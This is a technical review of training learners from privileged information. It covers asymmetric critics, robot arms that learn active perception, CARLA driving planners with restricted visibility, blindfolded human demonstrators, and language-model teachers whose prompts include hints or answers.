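Cai and colleagues study the method in observable POMDPs, the class in which observations are informative but distillation can still fail. They judge the ordinary asymmetric actor-critic inefficient there and propose a belief-weighted version. It first uses the simulator's states to learn to calculate beliefs from recent observations and actions. The actor's updates then average the critic's values over the possible states, weighted by the belief, instead of using only the value for the simulator's actual state. After one growl on the left, for example, an update for opening the right-hand door would always use −6.5, whereas an ordinary update would use 10 in most cases and −100 in the rest.

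The learned beliefs are never exact, because the program estimates how the environment works from limited data. A central part of the proof shows that beliefs calculated with a slightly wrong model still recover from early mistakes as new observations arrive.

The number of training episodes that the belief-weighted version needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Earlier guarantees for this class, without privileged information, allowed quasi-polynomial growth, which is faster than any polynomial. For example, at a problem size of 100, n² is 10,000, while the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) is about 20 trillion. The computing time remains quasi-polynomial even with the privileged information.

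### Real robots that look before they act

A physical robot has no simulator to report the state, but engineers can add sensors during training. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained robot arms this way. Their method, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression, imitates recorded actions but gives each one the weight

weight = exp( A(s, h, a) / η )

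Here A is the advantage, or how much more reward the action earns than the recorded behaviour does on average, and h is the information available to the actor. The parameter η sets how sharply the weights differ. With η = 1, an advantage of 2 gives a weight of 7.4 and an advantage of −2 gives 0.14. Only the critic, which estimates the advantage, gets the extra sensors.

In a simulated task, a robot arm with only a wrist camera had to find an object and pick it up. The new method succeeded every time because it learned to scan the workspace first. Distillation from a teacher that knew the object's position started well but stopped improving at 80% success. The teacher always went straight to the object, and the learner ended up heading for the middle of the workspace, which failed when the object lay in a corner.

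In a task on a physical robot arm, the actor received only the object's initial position and the arm's joint readings, so it had to pick up a sweet without seeing it. The critic received running estimates of the object's position. The table gives success rates. "Offline" means training on recordings alone, and "online" adds 1,200 steps of practice on the robot.

| Method | Grasped | Picked up |
|---|---|---|
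| Behaviour cloning | 47% | 41% |
| Ordinary critic, offline | 65% | 62% |
| Ordinary critic, online | 71% | 55% |
| Privileged critic, offline | 88% | 71% |
| Privileged critic, online | 94% | 89% |

In four more tasks, a larger arm with a wrist camera had to search for a toy among shelves, drawers and cabinets. Once an object detector had found the toy in the camera image, π0, a general-purpose robot policy, took over and tried to grasp it. During training, the critic also received the toy's outline and location in the image. The table shows how often the robot grasped the toy.

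| Method | Bookshelf, pineapple | Bookshelf, duck | Shelf and cabinet | Shelves, cabinet and floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged critic | 44% | 44% | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary critic | 0% | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20% | 17% | 15% | 15% |
| π0 alone | 17% | 33% | 10% | 20% |
| π0 directed by a vision-language model | 28% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Hand-programmed search | 44% | 22% | 45% | 30% |

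The comparison with the ordinary critic is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in what the critic and value networks receive as input. The hand-programmed search, which visits every hiding place in turn, matched the new method on one task and did slightly better on another, but it needed three to seven times as many steps. No success rate exceeded 50%, and the rates depend on π0's grasping as well as on the search.

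The searching policies learned only from recordings, about 30 to 150 per task, with no practice on the robot. The recordings therefore had to include some searching by the people who operated the arm, and the method had to pick out the useful parts. If nobody in the recordings had looked for the toy, the weights would have had no searching to strengthen.

### When the weights reward a lucky guess

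Hu's method applies the exponential in its weights separately for each hidden state. An action that is excellent in one state and terrible in another can therefore get a high average weight, a drawback that the tiger problem illustrates.

Take perfect hearing and an actor that already opens the correct door after listening. Listening first brings a total of 9. A blind guess brings 10 half the time, and −100 in the other half, which gets almost no weight. In each round of training, the odds of listening rather than guessing are therefore multiplied by about

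exp(9/η) / ( ½ exp(10/η) ) = 2 exp(−1/η)

With η = 10 this factor is 1.8, so the actor listens more and more often. With η = 1 it is 0.74, and the actor gradually stops listening. The threshold is η ≈ 1.44, the same as for the teacher that is penalized for disagreeing with its learner. As η approaches zero, only the best action for each hidden state keeps any weight, and the method becomes imitation of a fully informed expert.

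This follows from how the paper derives the weights. It first finds the best policy that may depend on the hidden state, and then the closest policy that doesn't. The second step itself copies a better-informed expert. Averaging the advantage over the hidden states before taking the exponential would avoid the problem, because a blind guess would then have an advantage of −45. Hu and colleagues reject a critic without the state partly because one-step training gives it wrong values, as in the example of the two dark rooms. But a critic that has the state could supply the advantage in each hidden state, and the algorithm could then average these over the belief.

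### When a state-only critic does little harm

Privileged critics are common in robotics. Lambrechts and colleagues list fusion plasma control, drone racing and the racing game Gran Turismo among the successes that benefited from asymmetric training, usually through the critic. Ren's robot dog and FOCUS, both from 2026, also use privileged critics. Leaving the history out keeps the critic small and fast, and in many tasks it does little harm to performance.

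Baisero and Amato prove that the state-only critic is unbiased if each observation corresponds to exactly one state and the actor uses only the latest observation. They expect it to help also in tasks that nearly meet these conditions, such as those where a camera captures nearly everything. Walking robots often face such tasks.

An engineer can also give the critic the actor's input alongside the state. If the actor works from the last five camera frames, a critic that receives the state and the same five frames is the repaired critic. It needs no more of the history, because the actor's behaviour depends only on those frames.

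The bias also shrinks if the algorithm looks more than one step ahead. Many robot-training programs score an action by its own error plus the errors of later steps, weighted by another factor of λ for each step, often 0.95. At λ = 1, the score is the reward that followed minus V(s). The critic then only provides a reference level, and a state-only critic causes no bias, because the actor chose its action without seeing the state. In the tiger problem at a lead of two, with V = 5.2 and λ = 0.95, listening scores about 2.4 and opening 1.5, so the actor correctly keeps listening. Training is noisier, however, because the score now includes the randomness of every later step.

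A state-only critic is most likely to do harm when the learner must find something out, the state doesn't record whether it has, and the algorithm looks only one step ahead. If the engineer knows what the learner must discover, adding a single input to the critic may remove most of the bias. In Heaven-Hell, this input would record whether the learner has visited the priest.

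## Training driving policies from planners that see the whole scene

Researchers who train driving policies in simulation mostly have the learner copy a teacher. They usually use CARLA, an open-source 3D simulator of several towns with traffic and weather. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), the teacher is often a hand-written program and receives the true state of every traffic light and the true motion of every vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian. The learner has only sensors such as cameras and a laser scanner.

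PDM-Lite, an openly available planner, is a typical teacher. It searches the lane map for a route and shifts the route sideways where a parked car or roadworks block the lane. It then chooses a speed from the speed limit, the distance to the traffic ahead and a forecast of whether the car's outline will overlap with another road user's. The planner doesn't use cameras, but the simulator records what the car's cameras would have shown, and the learner trains on those images paired with the planner's path and speed.

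### Learning by Cheating

The two-stage method takes its name from *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The first stage trained a teacher network on about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The teacher received a map of the surrounding 64 by 64 metres, with the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians marked, and predicted the next few points the car should drive to. The second stage trained a learner with one forward camera to predict the same points as the teacher. Both networks also received the car's speed and one of four commands: follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight.

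The autopilot's recordings contain one course of action for each moment. The teacher network can also label the learner's own path, as in DAgger, and it can label each image for all four commands at once. When the car is halfway through a left turn, the recording shows only how to finish it, but the teacher also supplies the points for suddenly turning right from there. Some of these labels show how to recover from an awkward position.

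The table shows how often each version of the learner reached its goal in a town and weather that it had not trained on.

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Copy the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copy the teacher network on the recordings, one command per image | 16% |
| The same, plus situations the learner reaches | 64% |
| Copy the teacher on the recordings, all four commands | 96% |
| All four commands, plus situations the learner reaches | 100% |

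Training in two stages did not help by itself. The gain came from the extra labels, and using the planner's labels for all four commands raised success more than DAgger did. The policy trained to copy the autopilot directly may look worse than it should, because earlier teams had added noise to the autopilot's driving so that the data would include recoveries, and Chen's team did not.

In 2019, the learner succeeded in every trial of the original CARLA benchmark in the new town and weather, where the best earlier system had succeeded in 90% of trials on the hardest task. That benchmark didn't count collisions as failures. On the NoCrash benchmark, which did, the learner succeeded in 85% of trials in dense traffic, compared with 67% for the best earlier system.

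A later version of CARLA changed the graphics and the behaviour of pedestrians, and the learner's success rate in the same condition fell to 39%. The teacher network reached only 45% there, and the autopilot 59%. The learner was already close to its teacher in dense traffic, so a better teacher was the obvious next step.

### When a better planner stopped helping

For a while, giving the teacher more information improved both the teacher and the learner. Chen's teacher had a map of positions at one moment, without speeds. Chitta and colleagues later gave a hand-written planner exact speeds and other drivers' intentions, and both the planner and its learner improved.

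By 2025 the learners had fallen far behind the planners they imitated. Researchers compare the two by driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. On Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each, the planner PDM-Lite scored 73, while TransFuser++, a strong learner trained on its driving, scored about 23.

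Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, attribute part of this difference to three mismatches between planner and learner, which they call asymmetries.

Visibility asymmetry arises when the planner reacts to something outside the learner's view. Suppose the planner passes 50 parked vans and brakes at one of them because a pedestrian is standing behind it. The 50 camera images look alike, so the learner brakes at 2% of vans, whether or not anyone is there. If it was raining in that one recording, the learner may instead wrongly learn to brake at vans in the rain.

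Uncertainty asymmetry arises when the learner can see something but can't measure it well. Suppose a left turn across oncoming traffic takes 3.5 seconds and a car is 40 metres away. At 10 metres per second the car arrives in 4 seconds, and at 13 it arrives in about 3. The planner knows the speed exactly, so it turns in the first case and waits in the second. A learner that can't tell the cases apart copies the average of turning and waiting, and even one that can roughly judge the speed has copied a turn that leaves half a second to spare.

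Intent asymmetry arises because the planner follows a complete route, while TransFuser++ gets a single target point that may be far ahead. If the point is in the next lane, the learner can't know where it should change lanes. Nguyen and Fauth's team found that TransFuser++ often steered straight at the point, ignoring the traffic in between.

### Taking information away from the planner

PDM-Lite has no trainable parameters, so the team changed its inputs and rules by hand. In an earlier draft of *LEAD*, the simulator labels every pixel of the learner's camera image with the object it belongs to, and the program counts the pixels for each vehicle and pedestrian. It then removes any vehicles and pedestrians the learner couldn't see from the planner's input. The planner also responds only to traffic lights within the camera's view. Since the learner isn't told the speed limit, the planner drives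 no faster than the traffic around it, even where the limit is higher.

To reduce the planner's reliance on exact speeds, the team had it brake for visible, nearby hazards whether or not it forecasts a collision. In *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues add that it stops for a moving pedestrian as soon as enough pixels are visible. PDM-Lite had often stopped late, which gave the learner a weak signal. During turns across traffic, the new planner doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles in its collision check, so it needs a larger gap. It also drives more slowly in rain, in fog and at night.

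The team recorded the new planner on the same routes and retrained the same TransFuser++ network on a dataset of the same size. The network's score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The planner itself scored no better than before (73 on the long routes and 96.8 on the short ones), so the network's gains did not come from copying a better driver.

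The learner drove more safely on the long routes, but it did not get further. According to the earlier draft, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.37 to 0.65 per kilometre and red-light violations from 0.58 to 0.05. Average route completion fell from 71% to 63%, with large variation between runs. The drop in red-light violations may be partly because the new planner stops further back from the line. PDM-Lite sometimes stopped so close to it that an overhead light was hard for the camera to see.

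The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from hiding information, because the team changed what the planner sees and how cautiously it drives together, and reports one result for both. Other settings changed too, including the planner's top speed in urban junctions, which fell from 17.8 to 7 metres per second. A slower planner that still reacted to hidden cars might also have produced a safer learner.

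### Giving the learner more

For the route, the team instead added to the learner's input. TransFuser++ processed the scene with a large network and gave the target point only to the small network that received the large network's output. Nguyen and Fauth's team removed the small network and fed in the target point alongside the scene. They then replaced the single target point with the previous, current and next ones. The table shows the results as these and the later changes are added one at a time.

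| Learner after each change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on the restricted planner | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point moved earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Radar | 42.6 | 90.0 |
| Larger and more varied dataset | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| Tuned controller | 57.7 | 94.7 |
| Larger image network | 62.9 | 95.3 |

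Moving the target point gave the learner no new information, yet it helped far more on the long routes than adding the two extra points did. The extra points gained 1.4, which is within the variation between runs. Much of what the paper calls intent asymmetry was therefore a fault in the network. The car also left its route more often after the change, because the learner had lost its habit of steering at the target point, which used to bring the car back after it strayed.

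Across the whole table, the restricted planner accounts for 11.5 of the 40 points gained on the long routes and 1.4 of the 12 gained on the short ones. About half the improvement on each benchmark came from the changes to sensors, data and engineering in the last four rows.

The finished learner, TransFuser v6, still has trouble in unfamiliar places. It scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted driving score, against 58.5 for PDM-Lite, on routes averaging 12 kilometres in a town missing from its training data. When the training data included that town, the learner scored 14.7 with the same sensors, so the information its sensors miss can't explain the whole difference.

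The learner also fails at behaviour the planner rarely demonstrated. On Fail2Drive, a 2026 benchmark that pairs familiar routes with altered copies, its combined score fell from 98 to 12 when a wall blocked the road. Fail2Drive attributes the remaining gap between learner and planner largely to behaviour cloning, and suggests DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

### Evidence from recorded real driving

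Nguyen and Fauth's team also tested their approach on recordings from real cars. The learner sees the recorded images and plans the next four or five seconds. The NAVSIM benchmark scores the plan for safety, progress and comfort. For the Waymo recordings, people rated several possible paths, and the plan's score depends on how close it comes to those paths. The team trained one learner on real recordings only and another on both real recordings and simulated images.

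| Benchmark | Real data only | With simulated data | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 94.5 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 28.3 | 31.4 | 51.3 |
| Waymo | 7.51 | 7.76 | 8.10 |

The gains are small but appear on all three benchmarks. To avoid mixing two driving styles, the team trained the learner to drive only from the real recordings and used the simulator only for perception labels, such as the positions of vehicles and lanes. The gains therefore don't show that the restricted planner's driving carries over, and an unrestricted planner might have served just as well to collect the simulated images.

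These benchmarks would be a poor test of caution anyway. In NAVSIM v1, the learner commits to a four-second path based on what it has seen so far, so slowing down at a hidden junction can't show it anything new and loses it points for progress. NAVSIM v2 adds follow-up scenes rendered from nearby positions, but the car still never drives freely. The team lists closed-loop tests on real roads as future work and leaves open whether the same changes would help with human demonstrators, who usually can't see behind other vehicles either.

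### Caution before a blind corner

A driver approaching a junction hidden by a hedge slows down to shorten the car's stopping distance and to have more time to look before it is too late to stop. Drivers also edge forward until they can see the side street, almost purely to gather information. A planner that sees through the hedge has no reason to slow down or edge forward when the side street is empty, so it drives past at full speed.

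PDM-Lite's rules respond to the vehicles and pedestrians in its input, so hiding the side street from it does not make it slow down. If the visibility check deletes a cyclist behind the hedge, the planner drives as if the cyclist were not there. The learner can now copy the planner exactly, but it learns to treat every hidden space as empty.

Nguyen and Fauth's team therefore wrote the caution in by hand. For each camera, the program calculates

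score = (distance the camera can see / maximum distance) × share of usable points

where the points are places in the scene that the camera captures. If a camera sees 20 metres out of a possible 50 and 60% of its points are usable, the score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. When the score is low near a junction, the planner slows down in advance, and it also slows in streets lined with parked cars. The learner can copy this because the reason for slowing is in its own images.

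Together, the visibility adjustments lower the speed by at most 1.75 metres per second, for example from 30 to 23.7 kilometres per hour. With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from the higher speed and 7 from the lower. If a child steps out 8 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the child at about 17 kilometres per hour.

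Slowing down is useful protection, but it teaches the learner little about moving to get a better view. The visibility and uncertainty changes affect only the planner's speed, not its path, so the recordings contain no car that moves over in its lane to see past a van. The team did not report how the learner behaves at blind corners with and without the rule. The engineers chose the size of the slowdown and kept it small partly because the benchmarks penalise slow driving.

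Limiting what the planner can see produces behavior that nobody wrote into its rules. The project page for *LEAD* shows the new planner pulling into a gap that turns out to be unsafe, then negotiating with the oncoming car to get out. PDM-Lite saw the other car earlier and avoided the situation, so its recordings contained no such recovery.

A planner could also learn how cautious to be, as A2D's teacher did with the parked truck. Some CARLA planners already learn by reinforcement learning, and one trained with the learner's view of the road could learn to slow down or edge forward when something blocked that view. How much it slowed would depend on how often the simulator put someone behind the van. Benchmark routes contain far more such surprises than ordinary streets, so a planner trained on them would probably be too cautious for a real town.

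## Collecting human demonstrations a robot's sensors can support

Engineers can change the inputs to a driving planner, but a person demonstrating a task uses their own sight, touch and memory. In teleoperation, the usual method, an operator steers the robot with a joystick, a copy of its arms or a virtual-reality headset. In hand guiding, the person moves the robot's arm by hand. With either method, the person often stands beside the robot and looks directly at the scene, while the robot records only its camera images and joint readings.

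The recordings then leave out anything the person didn't need to do. Someone who can lean over and see into a box reaches straight for the object inside, and the robot doesn't record the lean. An operator can judge depth with two eyes, so they don't bring a camera closer to check a distance. A person guiding the arm by hand can feel that a peg has jammed without having to check. An operator who put a toy in the second drawer a minute ago opens only that drawer.

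A demonstrator's extra information can also lead to actions that the robot's observations don't explain. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, gives the example of a person who steers around an obstacle that the robot can't detect. The robot learns to make the detour even when there is no obstacle. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) describes the mismatch formally by making the human's actions depend on one history of observations and the robot's on another. The averaging result therefore applies to human demonstrators too. But a recording can't label new situations as a teacher program can, so most of the remedy has to happen during collection.

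### Operating through the robot's own cameras

The easiest remedy is to let the operator see only what the robot sees. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the manual for a set of robot-learning tools, gives the rule of thumb that you should be able to do the task yourself by looking only at the camera images.

In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of recording demonstrations for small wheeled robots that push 28 boxes into a hole in the middle of an arena 3.5 metres square. An operator steered one robot with a joystick, and many of the recordings included other robots that stood still or drove themselves. The operator watched the whole arena for one set of recordings and only the live picture from the robot's front camera for the other. Each set had 20,000 image-command pairs, about an hour of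 driving. Every policy trained on the camera-only recordings did substantially better than its counterpart trained on the full-view recordings.

Tripling the full-view recordings to 60,000 pairs brought only limited gains for the policy trained among moving robots. The team suggests that improving how demonstrations are collected may be more promising in that setting.

Each score is the average of three runs, and one operator made all the recordings for this task. The advantage may therefore come partly from how this person drives when looking through a camera, perhaps more slowly or more consistently. Even with the same camera view, the operator can have more information than the policy, because they can remember a box seen a minute ago, while the policy's input covers about the last second.

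The way the interface draws the scene also matters. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 novices to put a mug into a box with a simulated robot hand. Some saw the hand's real shape, which hides part of the scene, and others saw only dots at its fingertips and joints. Novices for whom the thumb and index finger dots stood out succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 320 of 600 for those who saw the hand's real shape.

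But these 441 demonstrations produced the worst of the three novice-trained policies, with a 46.3% success rate, when the policy's input was a point cloud from a depth camera. They produced the best one, with a 57.3% success rate, when the policy received the positions of the same dots and of two points on the mug. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only six novices and the two policies also used different networks. Still, it is risky to improve the operator's display without checking that the policy can use the same cues.

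### Recording where the operator looks

An operator who sees only through the robot's cameras can't do a task that requires information those cameras miss. The next remedy is to let the operator move a camera, and to record its movement as part of the demonstration. In *Learning to Look Around*, Sen, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a five-joint robot neck that let operators peek around obstacles. In three tasks, policies trained with the neck compared favourably with policies that used a static wide-angle camera.

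*Vision in Action* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-joint robot arm as the robot's neck and a phone as its camera. The operator wears a headset that shows the scene as captured by the phone's camera, and the neck follows the operator's head. The policy is trained by ordinary behaviour cloning to predict the neck's movements along with those of the two working arms, so it also learns where to look.

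The team collected 150 demonstrations of taking an object out of a bag, 125 of moving a cup from a deep shelf to a saucer under another shelf, and 260 of putting a lime into a pot and the pot onto a trivet. They tested each policy 10 times on the bag task and 20 times on each of the others. On average, the moving camera did 45% better (apparently percentage points) than a fixed chest camera with two wrist cameras. Adding the wrist cameras to the moving one lowered success by about 18%, perhaps because the extra images distracted a policy trained on so little data.

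All the cameras recorded the same demonstrations, which removes differences in the operator's skill. But the operator always saw through the moving camera, so the policy with chest and wrist cameras was copying someone who saw more than it did. Its failures come from both poor cameras and an imitation gap. An operator who had only the chest and wrist cameras might have pushed a wrist camera into the shelf to look, and the robot could have copied that.

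*TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026), a set of simulated tasks with about 2,200 demonstrations, also compares cameras on identical recordings. In one task, a coloured card tells the robot which of two objects to lift, so it must look at the card first. Policies that controlled a head camera succeeded 8 to 26 percentage points more often than policies with a fixed one, depending on the robot and the learning method, and the benefit varied from task to task. The fixed camera could see the whole workspace, so part of the gain may come from a closer view rather than access to hidden information. The fixed-camera policies also learned to pause before reaching, because the operator had stopped to look at that point in the recordings.

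The policies learned where to look. In successful attempts, the camera pointed a median of 7.5 degrees away from the target object once the head had settled before a grasp, compared with 52 degrees at the start. Success dropped sharply when Spigler moved the objects outside the range covered by the demonstrations or changed the robot's starting pose.

A robot with two arms can use the idle one to aim a camera. *Towards Exploratory and Focused Manipulation with Bimanual Active Perception* (2026) recommends keeping both the working gripper and the object in view, because policies did worse when the gripper was not visible.

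*Observer-Actor* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best view, so the operator doesn't have to demonstrate the search for it. During collection, the operator places the camera arm wherever the view seems clearest. When the robot performs the task itself, its two arms first photograph the scene from six preset positions. A program then builds a three-dimensional model and finds an unblocked viewpoint that resembles the operator's. Behaviour cloning succeeded 75% more often than with a static camera in open scenes, and 143% more often when something blocked the view. These gains are relative, so the absolute improvement could be small if the static camera rarely succeeded. The camera also stops moving before the task begins, so the method won't help a robot that has to open a drawer to find out what is inside.

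### Adding a sensor or a memory

When the operator relies on touch, looking doesn't give the robot the information it needs. The obvious remedy for the fruit-picking robot is a touch sensor in its gripper, as long as the sensor also records during the demonstrations.

A robot may already be able to sense force indirectly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the policy both the position the operator commanded and the position the arm reached. The difference grows when the arm pushes against something or lifts a weight. In one task, the robot has to sort identical-looking blocks of 50 and 350 grams, which it can tell apart only once it starts to lift them. The policy needs no force sensor, but engineers still have to choose how much of the past it receives for each task.

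An operator can use memory of earlier events that the policy lacks. Xiong's team notes that its policy has no memory, so a robot searching for the lime may check the same place twice. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) lets the operator store a pose of the arm during a demonstration, and the policy learns when to do the same. On a simulated task of clearing away a mug, this raised success from 20.3% to 32.3%. With the stored pose, the policy also doesn't have to reproduce a precise movement, so the gain may not come from memory alone.

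*RMBench* (2026), which compares policies on nine simulated tasks that require memory, found that a memory component helps only if the policy can't get the same information elsewhere. Even then, the main difficulty was noticing when one step of the task had ended. More memory can also do harm, as with the cloned driving policies that learned to repeat their last command. To make such shortcuts less likely, *Memory Without Curation* (2026) first trains the memory on a separate signal, then trains it together with the policy.

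### Blindfolding the demonstrator

An operator who sees only the robot's images may still know something they don't show, such as which drawer holds the toy. If a colleague puts the toy away while the operator is out of the room, the operator has to search for it, and the recordings will show how to search.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) deliberately withheld information from human operators. The operators steered a robot arm to insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes, watching through cameras on the robot's wrist. For each training shape, the team collected 400 demonstrations with an unmasked view and 400 in which software masked the hole, so the operator had to try different angles until the peg went in. The team then tested the trained policies 24 times on each of ten shapes.

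The team also tried random noise in place of the mask. The table shows success rates for policies trained on the square and the star only.

| Operator's view | Demonstrations that succeeded | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
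| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Noise up to 100 helped almost as much as the mask, but noise up to 200 was so strong that the demonstrators often failed too. The team collected 400 demonstrations per noise level. If the masked row comes from the main experiment, which had 400 demonstrations per shape, the masked policy had twice as much data.

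In two maze games, some demonstrators saw the whole maze, while a "blindfolded" group saw only the area around their character. Policies cloned from either group did almost perfectly on the 200 training mazes, but the blindfolded group's policy did much better on new mazes. In a further test with 100 mazes, a policy cloned from 4,600 full-view demonstrations still did worse on new mazes than one cloned from 2,000 blindfolded demonstrations.

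Zisselman's team supports this with a bound on how much reward the cloned policy loses on new tasks. One term in the bound is proportional to

√( I / m )

where m is the number of tasks demonstrated and I is the amount of information about the particular task that the demonstrator uses. Suppose there are eight equally common peg shapes. A demonstrator who recognises the shape uses log 8, or about 2.1, and one who can tell only whether it is round or angular, with four shapes of each kind, uses log 2, or about 0.7. This term then shrinks as much as if the team had demonstrated three times as many shapes. The bound has a separate term for mistakes the blindfolded demonstrator makes, so a stricter blindfold isn't always better.

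The robot in this experiment received the original images, with the hole visible, so it saw more than the blindfolded people it copied. The results show that blindfolded people probe, that behaviour cloning can learn the probing, and that probing works on shapes the robot had not encountered. By the averaging result, the same recordings should also help a robot whose camera can't see the hole, but the experiment didn't test this directly. The policy also needs a memory, because a sensible next angle depends on the ones already tried.

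### Recordings without a reward

Sometimes engineers have only existing recordings and cannot make new ones. If they can score the recordings and some include searching, they can give the useful parts more weight, as Hu's team did with asymmetric advantage-weighted regression. Vuorio and colleagues consider the case where there is also no reward to score the recordings with. Their method, the Bayesian Solution to the Imitation Gap (BIG), uses the recordings to infer what the expert is trying to achieve, then finds a way for the learner to achieve it.

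The method assumes that one hidden fact, such as which door the tiger is behind, stays the same throughout an episode and that the reward doesn't depend on it directly. The first step is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain the expert's behaviour. BIG assumes that an expert who knows the hidden fact θ chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

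exp( Q(s, a, θ) / α )

where Q is the total future reward under a candidate reward function and α sets how often the expert makes poor choices. Candidates that make the recorded actions more probable gain weight by Bayes' rule. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions. The recordings don't state θ, so the method infers it from what happened in each one.

In the tiger problem, this reveals that the expert prefers the prize to the tiger, but it says nothing about listening, because the expert never listened. In the second step, the engineer therefore lists the situations in which exploring is safe and gives each one the reward

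k × (highest possible reward)

with k below 1. An engineer who is unsure of k can supply a range of values with probabilities. In the third step, the learner practises in a simulator using these rewards, updates its belief about θ as it goes, and learns the policy that best balances exploring against acting.

In the one-round tiger problem from the first section, the penalty for listening is a tenth of the prize, so k is −0.1, and the best policy listens until one door leads by three growls. With the other payoffs unchanged, it would wait for a lead of two at k = −0.5 and one at k = −2. At k = −5 it would open a door at once, like the plain imitator.

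Vuorio's team tested BIG on three simulated problems:

- In a version of the tiger problem, the learner listened longer and found the prize more often as k approached 1. At k = 1 it never opened a door.
- In a small network of states, the expert had to take a penalised route whenever a better one was closed, which was most of the time. Without inferring the hidden fact, the method misjudged what the expert wanted and the resulting policy did worse. With it, the policy matched one trained on the true reward.
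- In a grid maze that the learner saw as images, BIG with a suitable k did about as well as training on a hand-written reward. Without the prior on exploration, the learner began by choosing a door at random.

The method needs no reward signal, but the engineer must supply limits on the reward, because the expert never meets the tiger and the recordings can't show how bad that would be. The team set the limits at −100 and 10 and calls them arbitrary. The engineer must also know which exploratory actions are safe and have a simulator in which the hidden fact varies as it does in reality. The tests used exact formulas for the belief, which a real robot would have to approximate. Where people can still make new demonstrations, a few blindfolded ones may take less work than meeting these requirements.

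### What restricted demonstrations cost

Operators are slower when their view is restricted. Across five peg shapes, demonstrations averaged about 72 steps with a clear view and 149 with the hole masked. At ten steps per second, the mask adds about 50 minutes to 400 demonstrations of one shape, not counting the time to reset the robot. Masked demonstrations also varied far more in length.

Varied demonstrations are harder to learn from. *BEAC* (2025) studies robots that push objects they can't see, such as buried rocks, and points out that people find such tasks difficult and demonstrate them inconsistently. Practice helps, and agreeing on a search order may help too. Xiong's demonstrators always checked the lower shelf first and the upper one only if necessary.

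Headsets can also make operators sick, because the picture lags behind their head movements. Xiong's team reduced this by rendering the view from a stored three-dimensional scene while the robot's neck caught up. In a test with eight people, this method caused much less motion sickness than live video, though each demonstration took slightly longer. Six of the eight preferred it. The rendered picture is less sharp, so delicate work is harder.

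The robot may learn to be slow too. Zisselman's policies learned to probe for the angle of a hole even though their cameras showed it clearly, and the reported success rates don't account for the time this took. If speed matters and the robot will handle only familiar shapes, it makes sense to hide from the operator only what the robot can't see either.

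## Training language models from a teacher that sees hints or answers

A human demonstrator needs a blindfold to avoid seeing what the learner can't, but engineers choose every word of a language model's input, so they can give a teacher model extra information by editing its prompt.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its history is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token, and its policy is the probability it gives each possible next token. If the model is an agent that can call tools, such as a search engine or a shop's database, the history also contains the tools' outputs. The teacher, often the same model as the learner, sees the same history with something added to the prompt, such as a hint or the answer.

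What the learner lacks varies from task to task. A mathematics problem determines its answer, so a learner that doesn't have the answer strictly speaking lacks skill rather than information. A customer-service agent doesn't know a customer's order number until it looks it up. A programming assistant may not know a preference that the user never mentioned, and can find out only by asking.

### What engineers add to the teacher's prompt

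| Extra information | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | 14, for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2 |
| Worked solution | The derivative is 6x + 2, and 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 |
| Another model's actions, without its reasoning | Find the customer's id from the e-mail address, then fetch order 33 |
| Error feedback | "Division by zero" in line 73, with the input that caused it |
| Written skill | Check an order's status before offering a refund |
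| Comment on one mistake | This step assumes that n is even |

The last two examples are invented, and the others follow examples in the papers below. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) also lists instructions to be concise, and solutions chosen by majority vote, which need no answer key. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) adds source documents, and describes skills as natural-language text extracted from completed tasks. Some of this text exists before the learner starts writing, but error feedback depends on what the learner wrote, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

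Some companies hide the reasoning of their strongest models and show only a summary and the action, so engineers give the teacher a list of the other model's actions without its reasoning. This list is unusual privileged information because it includes the actions that gather information. For example, a teacher can see that the other model looked up a customer first. But if the list also gives the details of each call, it contains the customer's id, and the teacher could skip the look-up.

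### On-policy self-distillation

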